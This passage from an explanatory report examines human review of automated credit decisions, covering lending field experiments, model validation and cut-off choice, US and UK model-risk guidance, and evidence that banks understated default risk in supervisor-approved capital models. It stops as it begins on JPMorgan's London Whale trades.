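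A separate problem is that reviewers lose vigilance because there is rarely an error to find. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so people can get worse results with a very good AI than with a mediocre one. If the lender's model improved until only 0.4% of its decisions were wrong, a reviewer reading 48 files a day would see one error about every five working days. Crosman (2026) reported in June, in *Another potential AI problem*, that banks have begun to notice this loss of vigilance.

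Some direct evidence from lending suggests that tired reviewers do worse. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied loan officers at a Chinese company who made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers contributed less to profit at the busiest hours of the day and on working days around national holidays.

These problems make it hard to improve both *s* and *f*. A manager who tells reviewers to trust the model less will probably get more corrections but also more false overrides. To improve both, reviewers need some way to tell which decisions are wrong.

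### What reviewers know that the model does not

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) was for a while the standard summary of research on people working with AI. This meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better where people outperformed the AI to begin with.

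Comparing a human reviewer assisted by a model with the model alone sets a demanding standard, because a person may do much better with the model's help and still do worse than the model. But this is the relevant comparison for a lender that already has a working model.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) questions how general the result is, arguing that it reflects too little attention to human learning. People who never find out whether their overrides were right can hardly learn when to override. This objection to many experiments is reasonable, but loan officers also wait a long time for feedback and usually get none on the applicants they refuse.

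Another response is to use reviewers mainly as a source of information the model lacks. A reviewer who has the same data as the model has to interpret it better than the model does, which is difficult when the model was built from thousands of past loans. A reviewer who has an extra fact may not need better judgement. With the woman's card statement, an ordinary clerk can see that the model has the wrong credit limit. The clerk also has no reason to override the model in files where the statement and the model agree, so corrections rise without a matching rise in false overrides.

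In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information about the patient did. Lee and colleagues review research on staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the system had displayed it incorrectly, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval.

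Loan officers traditionally had what economists call soft information, meaning impressions and local facts that are hard to put in a database. Lending experiments show how much of this information still helps.

### Human and machine underwriters of car loans

The largest randomised comparison comes from one of the ten biggest American car lenders, which in 2013 introduced automated underwriting (deciding whether to lend and on what terms). For a time, the lender randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter, with equal probability. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) analyses the results, which cover about 2 million applications and 140,000 loans.

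The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers paid for part of the lender's gain. Since the comparison covers only loans the lender made, it cannot show which method wrongly refused more people.

Jansen and colleagues found two reasons for the gap, the first of which was incentives. Human underwriters bid against other lenders for each loan, and the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value for high-risk borrowers. Just below that limit, underwriters took on risky borrowers at attractive interest rates, apparently to win the business. The machine did not, and after 36 months its loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

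The second reason was complexity. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but worse on risky and complicated ones. A lender that automated the easy files and sent the hard ones to people would therefore be giving people the loans on which the machine does better.

However, these underwriters worked in place of the machine rather than reviewing its decisions. They followed a company guideline on how to weigh the risks, and may well have done better if they had seen the machine's estimate.

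### Letting lenders adjust the score

*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested what happens when people can add their own judgement to a model's. The lenders were 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later. They all used a platform that scored each customer with a neural network and recommended a credit limit. In December 2018 the platform gave a random half of the lenders a slider for moving the limit up or down, and told them to use it if they had private information about a customer.

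Over the following two months, late payments fell by 13% more for the lenders with the slider than for the other lenders. The lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more overall, typically making many small cuts and a few large increases.

Nearly all of the improvement came from customers that were private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones that used social media, apparently because the model already had enough information about them. The suppliers were also more likely to have written notes about the customers whose limits they changed most, which suggests that they were using real knowledge.

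Discretion worsened payment performance among customers that several suppliers competed to serve. But suppliers with the slider also received more orders, so some may have accepted extra risk in exchange for sales. The model predicted only late payment, and suppliers can reasonably have other goals.

The experiment compares more discretion with less, because even lenders without the slider could often depart from the recommended limit. The follow-up was short. Costello and colleagues could not observe the slider's settings, so they inferred its use from how much each supplier lent. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board.

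### Loan officers who decide with an AI's advice

The Chinese company in Chen and colleagues' study has tried all three arrangements. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped the model from charging risky borrowers more, and partly because competition was pushing it towards a broader range of small businesses. An officer now meets each applicant online for about half an hour before deciding.

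Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers in 2024. The average profit was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. But for about 43% of loans, the officer's changes reduced the profit.

The average gain is uncertain. Officers lent about 27% more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms, but nobody observed how loans on those terms would have turned out. The differences between loans are more informative, since errors in the estimate are less likely to explain them.

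Loan officers added more value when their notes contained soft information, such as a borrower's business prospects, help from family, or the explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, or when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also added less when they asked for financial data that the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the officers distrusted the AI.

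In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Soft information then added more value and conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI became more harmful. An officer who will be blamed for bad loans may be more inclined to redo the AI's work.

Two further field experiments examined what information reviewers need. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) gave loan evaluators either limited or rich information about applicants, and either showed or hid the algorithm's reasons. The evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview published by Arizona State University, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections; frequent disagreement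 made decisions worse.

Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but they chose better cases in which to disagree. They tended to object when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another. This mainly reduced wrong refusals, without significantly increasing risky approvals.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) found, in an experiment at a large Asian microloan company, that evaluators improved significantly when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. A lack of other information may be why explanations did so little in the Joint Research Centre experiment, where participants saw a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics but had nothing else to compare the grades with.

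### The best case for keeping reviewers

The strongest evidence for human underwriters comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the economy suddenly stopped resembling the data used to build the models. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compares automated and human underwriting of American car loans before and after the pandemic began. The lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen automated a larger share of decisions above certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a score are otherwise very similar, so comparing them is reasonably fair.

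Before the pandemic, the two methods performed equally well. Khoei estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within 36 months. That figure is hard to accept literally, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within that period. Khoei's method scales up a fairly small difference between borrowers on either side of a cut-off, which also magnifies any error.

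A second comparison gives a more plausible estimate of the effect of human review. The 36-month default rate rose by 2.6 percentage points more at lenders that automated everything than at lenders that also used human reviewers. The difference came mainly from borrowers with lower incomes and credit scores. Lenders differ in other ways, so this comparison isolates the effect less well than the first, but the result is in the same direction.

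Human underwriters responded by lending smaller amounts for shorter periods. Khoei suggests that they knew government relief had temporarily inflated credit scores by keeping missed payments off people's records, and that they could guess which industries would lay off workers. The models could not learn this until new repayment data arrived. The gap narrowed later, probably because lenders had updated the models.

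Once the trouble started, lenders with both systems sent only slightly more applications to human underwriters, because existing staff were busy and hiring was slow. A lender that wants this protection therefore has to employ some underwriters in ordinary times, when they may add little.

Together, the lending studies support the first premise of the case against sign-off, that reviewers do not reliably improve decisions at high volume. The evidence is strongest where reviewers have roughly the same information as the model, or where their employer rewards them for making loans. The studies don't support removing people from lending altogether. Discretion helped with little-known businesses, and when reviewers had detailed files and the model's reasons. Human review is also promising for appeals, since applicants bring facts of their own.

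The pandemic case is also a weaker argument for reviewing files one by one than it first appears. What the underwriters knew in the spring of 2020 applied to thousands of borrowers at once, so a manager who knew the same things could have lowered the maximum loan for every automated application that week, without waiting for repayment data to retrain the model. An underwriter who realises that credit scores have become misleading can correct perhaps 48 files a day, but telling whoever sets the cut-off could lead to a change that covers every application. Khoei's comparison does not show whether a fully automated lender that made such a change would have matched the human underwriters.

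## Reviewing the model before it is used

A scoring model gives the same score to any two applicants with the same data. If it miscalculates credit use for one applicant because a bank did not report her credit limit, it makes the same mistake for everyone whose file lacks a limit. This consistency is the main reason to believe the second premise of the case against sign-off, that a model's errors have shared causes, which people can find at the source.

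Suppose 2% of the lender's million applicants have a card with an unreported limit, and the fault leads the model to wrongly refuse one in five of these 20,000 people. The fault then causes 4,000 of the 40,000 wrong decisions. Correcting the code once would prevent all 4,000. Reviewers who catch half of the model's errors would prevent 2,000 of these, and would have to repeat the work the next year.

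Other errors have no shared cause. If a clerk enters an income of $25,000 instead of $52,000, the mistake is in one file, and changing the model will not correct it. The mix of shared and isolated errors will differ between lenders. A lender that takes its data electronically from credit bureaus and payroll companies will have fewer typing mistakes than one that works from paper forms, but a fault in an electronic feed can affect thousands of files.

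Design review is the search for shared causes before the model makes real decisions. The Federal Reserve guidance on model risk, which US bank regulators revised in April 2026, describes it in detail. So does *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Both documents describe good practice, but neither measures how many faults design review catches.

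### Purpose, data and outcome

Reviewers start with a written statement of what the model is for. A model that ranks new card applicants well may be poor at deciding which existing customers should get a higher limit, because it doesn't use what the bank has learned about them since they joined. The American guidance calls for further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. Under the British statement, firms should keep a list of all their models that compares each model's intended and actual use. For an AI agent, the written purpose also has to cover what the agent may do. The framework the OCC (2026) wrote for its examiners in November therefore starts with the actions a bank permits an agent to take.

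Reviewers then look at the data used to fit the model, especially who is missing from it. If a lender has always turned away applicants with less than a year in their job, it has no repayment records for them, and any prediction about them must be extrapolated from people with longer employment. The lender can buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, though this leaves out people whom every lender refused. It can also approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though it will lose money on bad loans. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the data to represent the customers on whom a firm will use the model. If the data does not, the firm should assess the effect, warn the model's users and treat the model as riskier.

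Someone also has to choose the outcome the model predicts. "Repays the loan" is too vague. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) fitted credit-card models to predict default of any severity within 24 months of opening the card. Under that definition, a mild default counts the same as a complete one, and a customer who stops paying in month 30 counts as not having defaulted. A lender could instead predict profit, which would favour people who carry a balance and pay interest for years.

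Accuracy statistics measure how well the model predicts the outcome its developers chose, so they will not reveal that the outcome was a poor choice. A reviewer of individual files is also unlikely to notice, since each decision will be consistent with its score. Someone has to ask directly whether the outcome is the right one to predict, ideally before the developers fit the model, when changing it takes the least work.

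### Validation and effective challenge

Once the developers have a model, independent validators examine its assumptions, data and computer code, and run tests of their own.

A design test would find the missing-limit fault quickly. A validator takes 1,000 files that include a credit limit, deletes the limit from each and scores them again. If many scores fall sharply, the model is penalising people for a gap in their bank's reporting. The test takes perhaps an afternoon and doesn't require waiting two years to see who repays. But the validator has to think of trying it, because a design test, unlike an audit of outcomes, usually finds only the kind of fault it was built to find.

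The American guidance uses the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They must understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. Suppose a validator finds the missing-limit fault a month before launch, but the validator's boss is the head of the card business, whose bonus depends on new accounts. The validator understands the model, but may lack the necessary independence and standing.

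These requirements are close to the five conditions for a useful reviewer of single decisions, but they are easier to meet because the lender needs a few well-placed validators rather than 100 well-placed reviewers. A validator can also spend weeks on one model, while a reviewer has ten minutes per file.

The two documents differ on how to secure independence. The PRA expects the banks it covers to give validators a reporting line separate from that of the people who develop and own the models. The Federal Reserve says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk staff. A small bank with one modelling team may find the American approach more practical. The British approach is easier for a supervisor to check, because an organisation chart shows reporting lines but not how rigorous a review was.

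### Testing on later data and under stress

Developers usually hold back some of their data from training and test the model on it. Blattner and colleagues, for example, fitted their models to 80% of their credit files and tested them on the other 20%. The test shows whether a model has picked up real patterns or only the quirks of particular borrowers.

A random split takes both parts from the same period. If unemployment was low throughout, the model will do well on the held-back files and may still fail in a recession. An *out-of-time* test partly addresses this. The lender might fit the model to loans made in 2021 and 2022 and test it on loans made in 2023. This is closer to how the lender will use the model, because it always scores people who apply after the developers have collected the data.

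Later data may still not include a bad year. The British statement therefore also calls for tests on plausible scenarios, such as a change in the economy or in the mix of customers. Developers should vary the inputs to find the range in which the model performs acceptably, and firms should assume the model is riskier to use outside the range of its original data. Validators can also compare it with alternative models, including any that are about as accurate but treat groups more equally.

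Stress tests depend on someone thinking of the right scenario. In 2019, high unemployment would have been an obvious scenario to test. A tester would have been less likely to think of the government relief that inflated credit scores during the pandemic.

### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose the lender refuses 30% of its million applicants a year, then raises the cut-off so that it refuses 31%. That change turns 10,000 approvals into refusals each year. A reviewer who reads 48 files a day would need about 208 working days, or about ten months, to read those 10,000 files.

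The reviewer would also be unlikely to object to any of the 10,000 refusals. The lender judges errors against its policy, and raising the cut-off changes that policy, so every refusal would count as correct. Only someone who reviews the cut-off itself can ask whether the policy is good.

There is a standard way to do so. Let *r* be the lender's profit on a customer who repays and *c* its loss on one who defaults. Approving someone whose chance of repaying is *p* brings an expected profit of *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *c*. This is positive only if

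*p* > *c* / (*r* + *c*)

If a customer who repays brings in $300 and a default costs $1,700, the lender should approve people whose chance of repaying is above 85%. A validator can check both dollar figures against the lender's accounts and check whether about 85% of people with the cut-off score repay.

This calculation also shows why a lender might not check its cut-off carefully. Suppose 85% was the right threshold, and the new cut-off refuses 10,000 people whose chances of repaying are between 85% and 86%. The lender gives up at most $20 on each, or $200,000 in total, which is small for a business of this size. A lender is always nearly indifferent about applicants near the cut-off, but being refused may matter a great deal to them. Outside supervisors therefore have a reason to check the cut-off even when the lender has chosen it sensibly for its own purposes.

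A review of the cut-off reaches 10,000 people, but it may correct far fewer errors, or none if the reviewer finds that 640 was right. The comparison shows how much depends on the cut-off, and therefore how much harm a bad one could do.

### Approval and later changes

At the end of the review, a manager or committee decides whether the lender may use the model. The approval can carry conditions, such as a limit on the size of loans until the lender has six months of results. The Prudential Regulation Authority makes whoever approves the model responsible for making sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations. Under the American guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, but it should consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely.

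Human sign-off on a model's design can become as much of a formality as sign-off on individual decisions. A committee that approves 40 models in a three-hour meeting spends an average of four and a half minutes on each. Moving oversight to the design level helps only if the reviewers there have the time and information that reviewers of individual decisions often lack.

Later changes to the model need a new review. Under the British statement, firms making a material change should compare the outputs of the old and new versions with actual outcomes. The lender could score last month's applications with both versions and examine every case where the decisions differ. If the new version changes 3% of decisions, the validators will have a fairly short list to review.

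Small changes are harder to control. Some models adjust their own parameters as new data arrive. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns in *PS6/23* (2023), its response to comments on the draft statement, that a series of minor adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a lender reviews any update that moves the average score by more than five points, and each monthly update raises it by two. No update triggers a review, but after a year the average has risen by 24 points. The lender can avoid this by comparing each update with the last version that validators examined, instead of with the previous month's.

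### American and British guidance

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the current American guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, and the OCC announced it in Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the general guidance of 2011 (SR 11-7) and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

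The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to a smaller bank whose models are unusually widespread and complex. A bank's assets are a poor guide to how many people its models affect. For example, if a lender approves 70% of a million credit card applications in a year and the new customers owe $3,000 each on average, those cards add only $2.1 billion to its assets.

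The guidance is also not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that a bank has skipped validation therefore needs grounds beyond the omission itself to criticize the bank.

The guidance does not cover agentic AI or generative AI, which produces text or other content. The regulators excluded both because they are new and changing quickly. Each bank must work out suitable controls through its own risk management. In April, the regulators announced plans to seek public comment on banks' use of AI. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

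Supervisors have since filled part of the gap with material for examiners. The OCC's November framework for "super intelligence", the agency's new term for AI, deals mainly with generative and agentic systems. It suggests closer controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. A basic rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received their own examination questions and risk tiers in September.

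The British statement, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and asks more of the firms it covers.

| | American guidance | British statement |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and some investment firms that may use their own models to calculate capital |
| Force | Not following it brings no criticism by itself | The supervisor expects firms to meet it and to assess themselves against it every year |
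| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | No exclusion; covers models with qualitative outputs |
| Fixed decision rules | Excluded if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them | Firms should consider including rules that are complex and important |
| Responsibility | Clear roles, which the bank chooses | A named senior manager answers for the whole framework |

The PRA originally proposed to apply the British statement to all the banks it supervises, but limited it to firms with approved capital models because it had not yet defined which smaller firms should get simpler rules. The PRA still tells the other banks that they must manage the risks of their models. The statement does not cover insurers or credit unions. In both countries, therefore, a firm can make a great many automated decisions about customers without being among the firms the detailed guidance is mainly meant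 for.

It may also be unclear whether the cut-off counts as a model. "Approve at 640 or above" is a fixed rule, so a bank might argue that the American guidance does not cover it. That argument is weak if the bank derived 640 from expected profits, because the rule then rests on economic theory. But a validation team that reviews only what meets the definition of a model could easily check the score and miss the cut-off.

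### Models that a lender cannot inspect

The second premise requires that errors have causes and that people can find them. Finding them is harder when another company built the model. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that a bank that buys a model may not receive the code, data or methods behind it. The Prudential Regulation Authority notes that vendors have no obligation to disclose proprietary information.

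Both regulators still expect the bank to validate what it buys. The bank can study the vendor's documentation, test the product and compare its predictions with how the bank's own customers behaved. This may show that scores are too low for customers of certain banks without revealing the missing limit that explains it. The deletion test may also be impossible, because a credit bureau often calculates a score from its own file on a person, which the bank cannot alter. The bank's remaining options are to persuade the vendor to fix the fault, adjust the scores itself or buy from someone else.

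A vendor can also update a model without telling the lender, whose validation report then describes a model it no longer uses. If the vendor allows test cases, the lender can check for updates by scoring the same few hundred invented applicants every week. If their scores change, the model has changed. This is less reliable for generative AI, which can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the lender would have to run each case many times and look for a change in the overall pattern of answers. In either case, the test can show that the model has changed but not why.

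Some models are hard to follow even for their builders, but when a model consists of explicit rules, an auditor can read the rules instead of the cases. In a medical example from *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 113 kidney allocation rules against published research instead of auditing 21,574 test cases one by one. The rules settled 93.5% of those cases, and the system set aside the other 6.5% for individual review because the evidence was too uncertain or the rules conflicted.

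A modern credit model may combine hundreds of variables through thousands of small calculations, with no list of rules that a person could read. Regulators could forbid such models, or allow them and find a way to check what matters.

### Restricting complex models or auditing them

Blattner and colleagues compare these two policies mathematically. In their theory, a lender builds a model and a regulator oversees it, but the two want somewhat different things. For instance, the regulator may care more about equal treatment of racial groups or about losses in a recession. The regulator cannot take in the whole model, so it sees only an "explanation", a simple formula that approximates the model's scores as a weighted sum of a few variables.

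The first policy allows the lender to use only a simple formula of this kind. The regulator understands it completely and can set every weight, but the predictions are less accurate. The second policy allows any model, provided that the weights in its explanation match values the regulator has set. The regulator then controls only the part of the model that the explanation captures, and the lender decides the rest.

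To see which is better for the regulator, let *L* be the predictions that the lender would prefer and *R* those that the regulator would prefer. Write *err*(*g*) for the average squared error that remains when the best simple formula approximates *g*. When the two disagree about the predictions themselves, allowing complex models is better if

*err*(*L* − *R*) < *err*(*R*)

The regulator should restrict complexity only when the part of its disagreement with the lender that the explanation misses is larger than the accuracy lost by insisting on a simple model. This happens when the disagreement is harder to describe in simple terms than good lending is. If the regulator and the lender disagree only about which groups of customers matter most, a fully flexible model needs no restriction, because the best prediction for each applicant is the same for both.

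Blattner and colleagues show that a regulator does better with a targeted explanation, built from the variables most closely related to its disagreement with the lender. Most explanation software is designed instead to summarise a model's behaviour as a whole. In one of their examples, people with a credit line secured on their home repay better than others in good times and worse in bad times. A regulator worried about recessions wants the model to treat such a credit line as a warning sign. Past defaults account for more of the variation in scores, but if the explanation covers only those, the lender can go on treating the credit line as a point in the applicant's favour.

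The paper tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used 518 variables, and each explanation used five. In the first test, the regulator wanted to reduce the difference in average scores between minority and other applicants. The table gives the resulting difference in approval rates if the lender approves everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

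| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, with the regulator's preferred weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation nearly eliminated the approval gap and gave more accurate predictions than the simple model. However, average predicted repayment still differed by about four percentage points between the groups. The approval gap could therefore reappear at a different cut-off, which is another reason to review the cut-off along with the model.

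In a second test, the regulator was concerned about recessions. Both the regulator and the lender again did better with a complex model and a targeted explanation than with the simple model the regulator would have imposed. This result depends on a large assumption about 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused. Nobody had observed whether these people would repay, so Blattner and colleagues assumed that all of them would repay in a good economy and default in a bad one.

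The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as well as the lender does how applicants' characteristics relate to repayment, and is limited only in how much of the lender's model it can take in. To set the required weights, the regulator has to work out what its own ideal model would predict. To do this, a supervisor would need good data and skilled modellers, and would face the same lack of information about refused applicants.

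The regulator must also know what it disagrees with the lender about, so the method is well suited to conflicts of interest but much less suited to mistakes. Neither the lender nor the regulator wants the model to misread a missing credit limit, for example, so an explanation aimed at racial gaps or recession losses would reveal that error only by chance, and validators would still have to look for it.

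Reviewing a model before it is used can avoid two problems with penalising lenders after their loans turn out badly. Blattner and colleagues point out that the results arrive late, and that a regulator who sees only the losses cannot easily tell a bad model from bad luck. But early review works only if the lender describes the model honestly. A lender that gains from a favourable verdict has a reason to shape what the regulator sees, as does a bank whose own risk model determines how much capital it must hold.

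## Bank capital models: what happened when supervisors approved models

A bank has to fund part of its lending with *capital*, which is money from its shareholders, including profits it has kept, rather than money it owes to depositors and other creditors. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need if a supervisor approves the models. Supervisors have approved such models for trading since the late 1990s and for loans since 2007. These approvals are the longest-running test of the third premise of the case against sign-off, that supervisors can judge models without being misled by the firms that build them.

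### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors whose standards take effect in a country once it puts them into law. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its *risk-weighted assets*. Its capital must be at least 8% of that total.

Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan to a company with no credit rating has a risk weight of 100%. A bank therefore needs €80,000 of capital for a €1 million loan, whether the company is thriving or struggling. Struggling companies pay higher interest, so a flat charge gives banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

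The model-based approach was meant to remove that reason. The bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, give figures for a typical German company loan. A €1 million loan with an estimated default risk of 0.38% needs €51,900 of capital. If the true risk is 0.54%, the loan should need €60,900, so the low estimate reduces the bank's required capital by €9,000. Banks value this reduction because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors, whose money is insured.

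### German banks' approved models

Behn and colleagues could measure the effect of this incentive because German supervisors approved the models gradually. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 applied to use their own models. Before moving loans to a model, a bank had to show that it had used that model internally for at least three years, and moving all its loans typically took five years. During that time, the bank's own estimates determined its required capital for some loans but not yet for others, and it reported estimates for both.

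| Average, 2008–2012 | Loans whose estimates determined capital | Loans whose estimates did not yet count |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated default risk only on loans where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, with a loan in each group. Estimates of the same company's default risk in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital.

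The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest among the borrowers that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter of the model-based loans, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. The capital formula is also steepest for these loans, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

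The supervisors had examined these models closely, and the approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate how likely all of them are to default, and a review that concentrates on ranking will miss this.

The understatement was also hard to see. Supervisors would probably have noticed if banks had cut their estimates for existing borrowers once a model was approved, but banks did not do so. The understatement was instead greater in newer loans. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. Staff may have become less inclined to record unfavourable impressions of a borrower, which the models could use as an input.

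Supervisors also judged one model at a time, with little data on each. Suppose a bank has 200 loans in its safest group. If its estimated default rate of 0.06% is right, it should see a default about once every eight years. If the true rate is 0.53%, it should average about one a year, but roughly a third of years will have none. Behn and colleagues had almost 238,000 yearly observations of model-based loans, as well as estimated interest rates, which supervisors did not see.

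None of this proves that banks deliberately misreported. Several banks may honestly estimate the same company's risk and get different answers, and the most optimistic one may offer the best terms and win the loan. Banks' risk estimates for the loans they made would then be too low on average, even if no bank had cheated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. They think the higher interest rates show that banks knew the loans were risky, but they had to infer those rates from loan balances and companies' interest payments, which they could do for only a small part of the sample.

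Two other results support the incentive explanation. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same company. Where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs, risk weights were lower even though losses were higher, so the problem is unlikely to be that banks had too little freedom to correct their models. Honest errors would be no less worrying for a supervisor, though, because the bank would still have too little capital and a search for misconduct would find nothing.

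### Different estimates for the same borrower

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used American data from 2010 to 2013, in which 15 very large banks reported on 14,870 loans they shared with other banks. For each loan and quarter, they compared a bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk with the median estimate of the banks that reported one. The average gap ranged from 25% below the median at one bank to 69% above it at another.

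Banks with less capital gave lower estimates of default risk. The study measures capital with the Tier 1 ratio, which is a bank's core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. When the ratio was one percentage point lower, the estimated default risk was about 0.07 percentage points lower, a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7%.

Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time, because banks with little capital may be more relaxed about risk. A bank's estimates still fell relative to other banks' when its capital ratio fell. The pattern was at least as strong among banks that had arranged the loan, which have less choice about taking part. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because banks with little capital joined only the loans they felt good about. The pattern was also stronger for private companies, where banks have more room for judgement.

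The study did not compare the estimates with defaults, so it shows which banks' estimates were low relative to others' but not which were right. Some disagreement is also legitimate. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences between banks' estimates to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

The German and American results conflict on one point. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a greater effect for risky borrowers, and reasoned that a bank needs a bigger cut there to get the same saving. The formula can explain either pattern after the fact, so neither alone is strong evidence of motive. The link between low capital and understatement, which appears in both countries, is better evidence.

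### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, began a review of their capital models in 2016. Supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), supervisors recorded more than 5,800 findings, meaning deficiencies that a bank had to correct, and rated about 30% of them as severe.

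Investigators found at least one severe problem with the estimates of default risk in 67% of investigations of models for loans to households and small businesses. They found severe problems in 95% of the investigations that examined estimates of how much the bank would lose after a default. Large companies default less often, so banks had less data of their own and sometimes used figures that did not represent their borrowers. About 60% of the investigations of trading models found a severe problem in how the bank estimated its possible losses.

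The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, of which 74% restricted a model or adjusted its results. Together with model changes approved during the review, these restrictions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by an estimated 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that is about €22 billion of extra capital. The ECB (2021) said in its announcement that the banks held more risk than they had estimated.

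The banks had behaved better than the number of findings suggests. Some findings arose because national supervisors had interpreted the rules differently or the rules had been unclear. The ECB also concluded that banks could keep using their models. But supervisors had approved these models before the review, so the €275 billion is a rough measure of what they had let through.

It also shows that a determined supervisor can find such problems, though the work took about five years and, by Behn and colleagues' account, around 100 staff. The ECB examined many banks with a common method, so it could recognise an unusually generous model more easily than national authorities could when each examined its own banks.

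### JPMorgan's "London Whale" model

Trading models usually estimate *value-at-risk*, the loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $100 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 100. Banks use the figure to calculate capital and to limit the risk their traders take.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Its London traders held such large positions that the trades became known as the "whale" trades. *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013), a letter from Senator Carl Levin to regulators, describes how the bank changed the model that was supposed to limit the trades.

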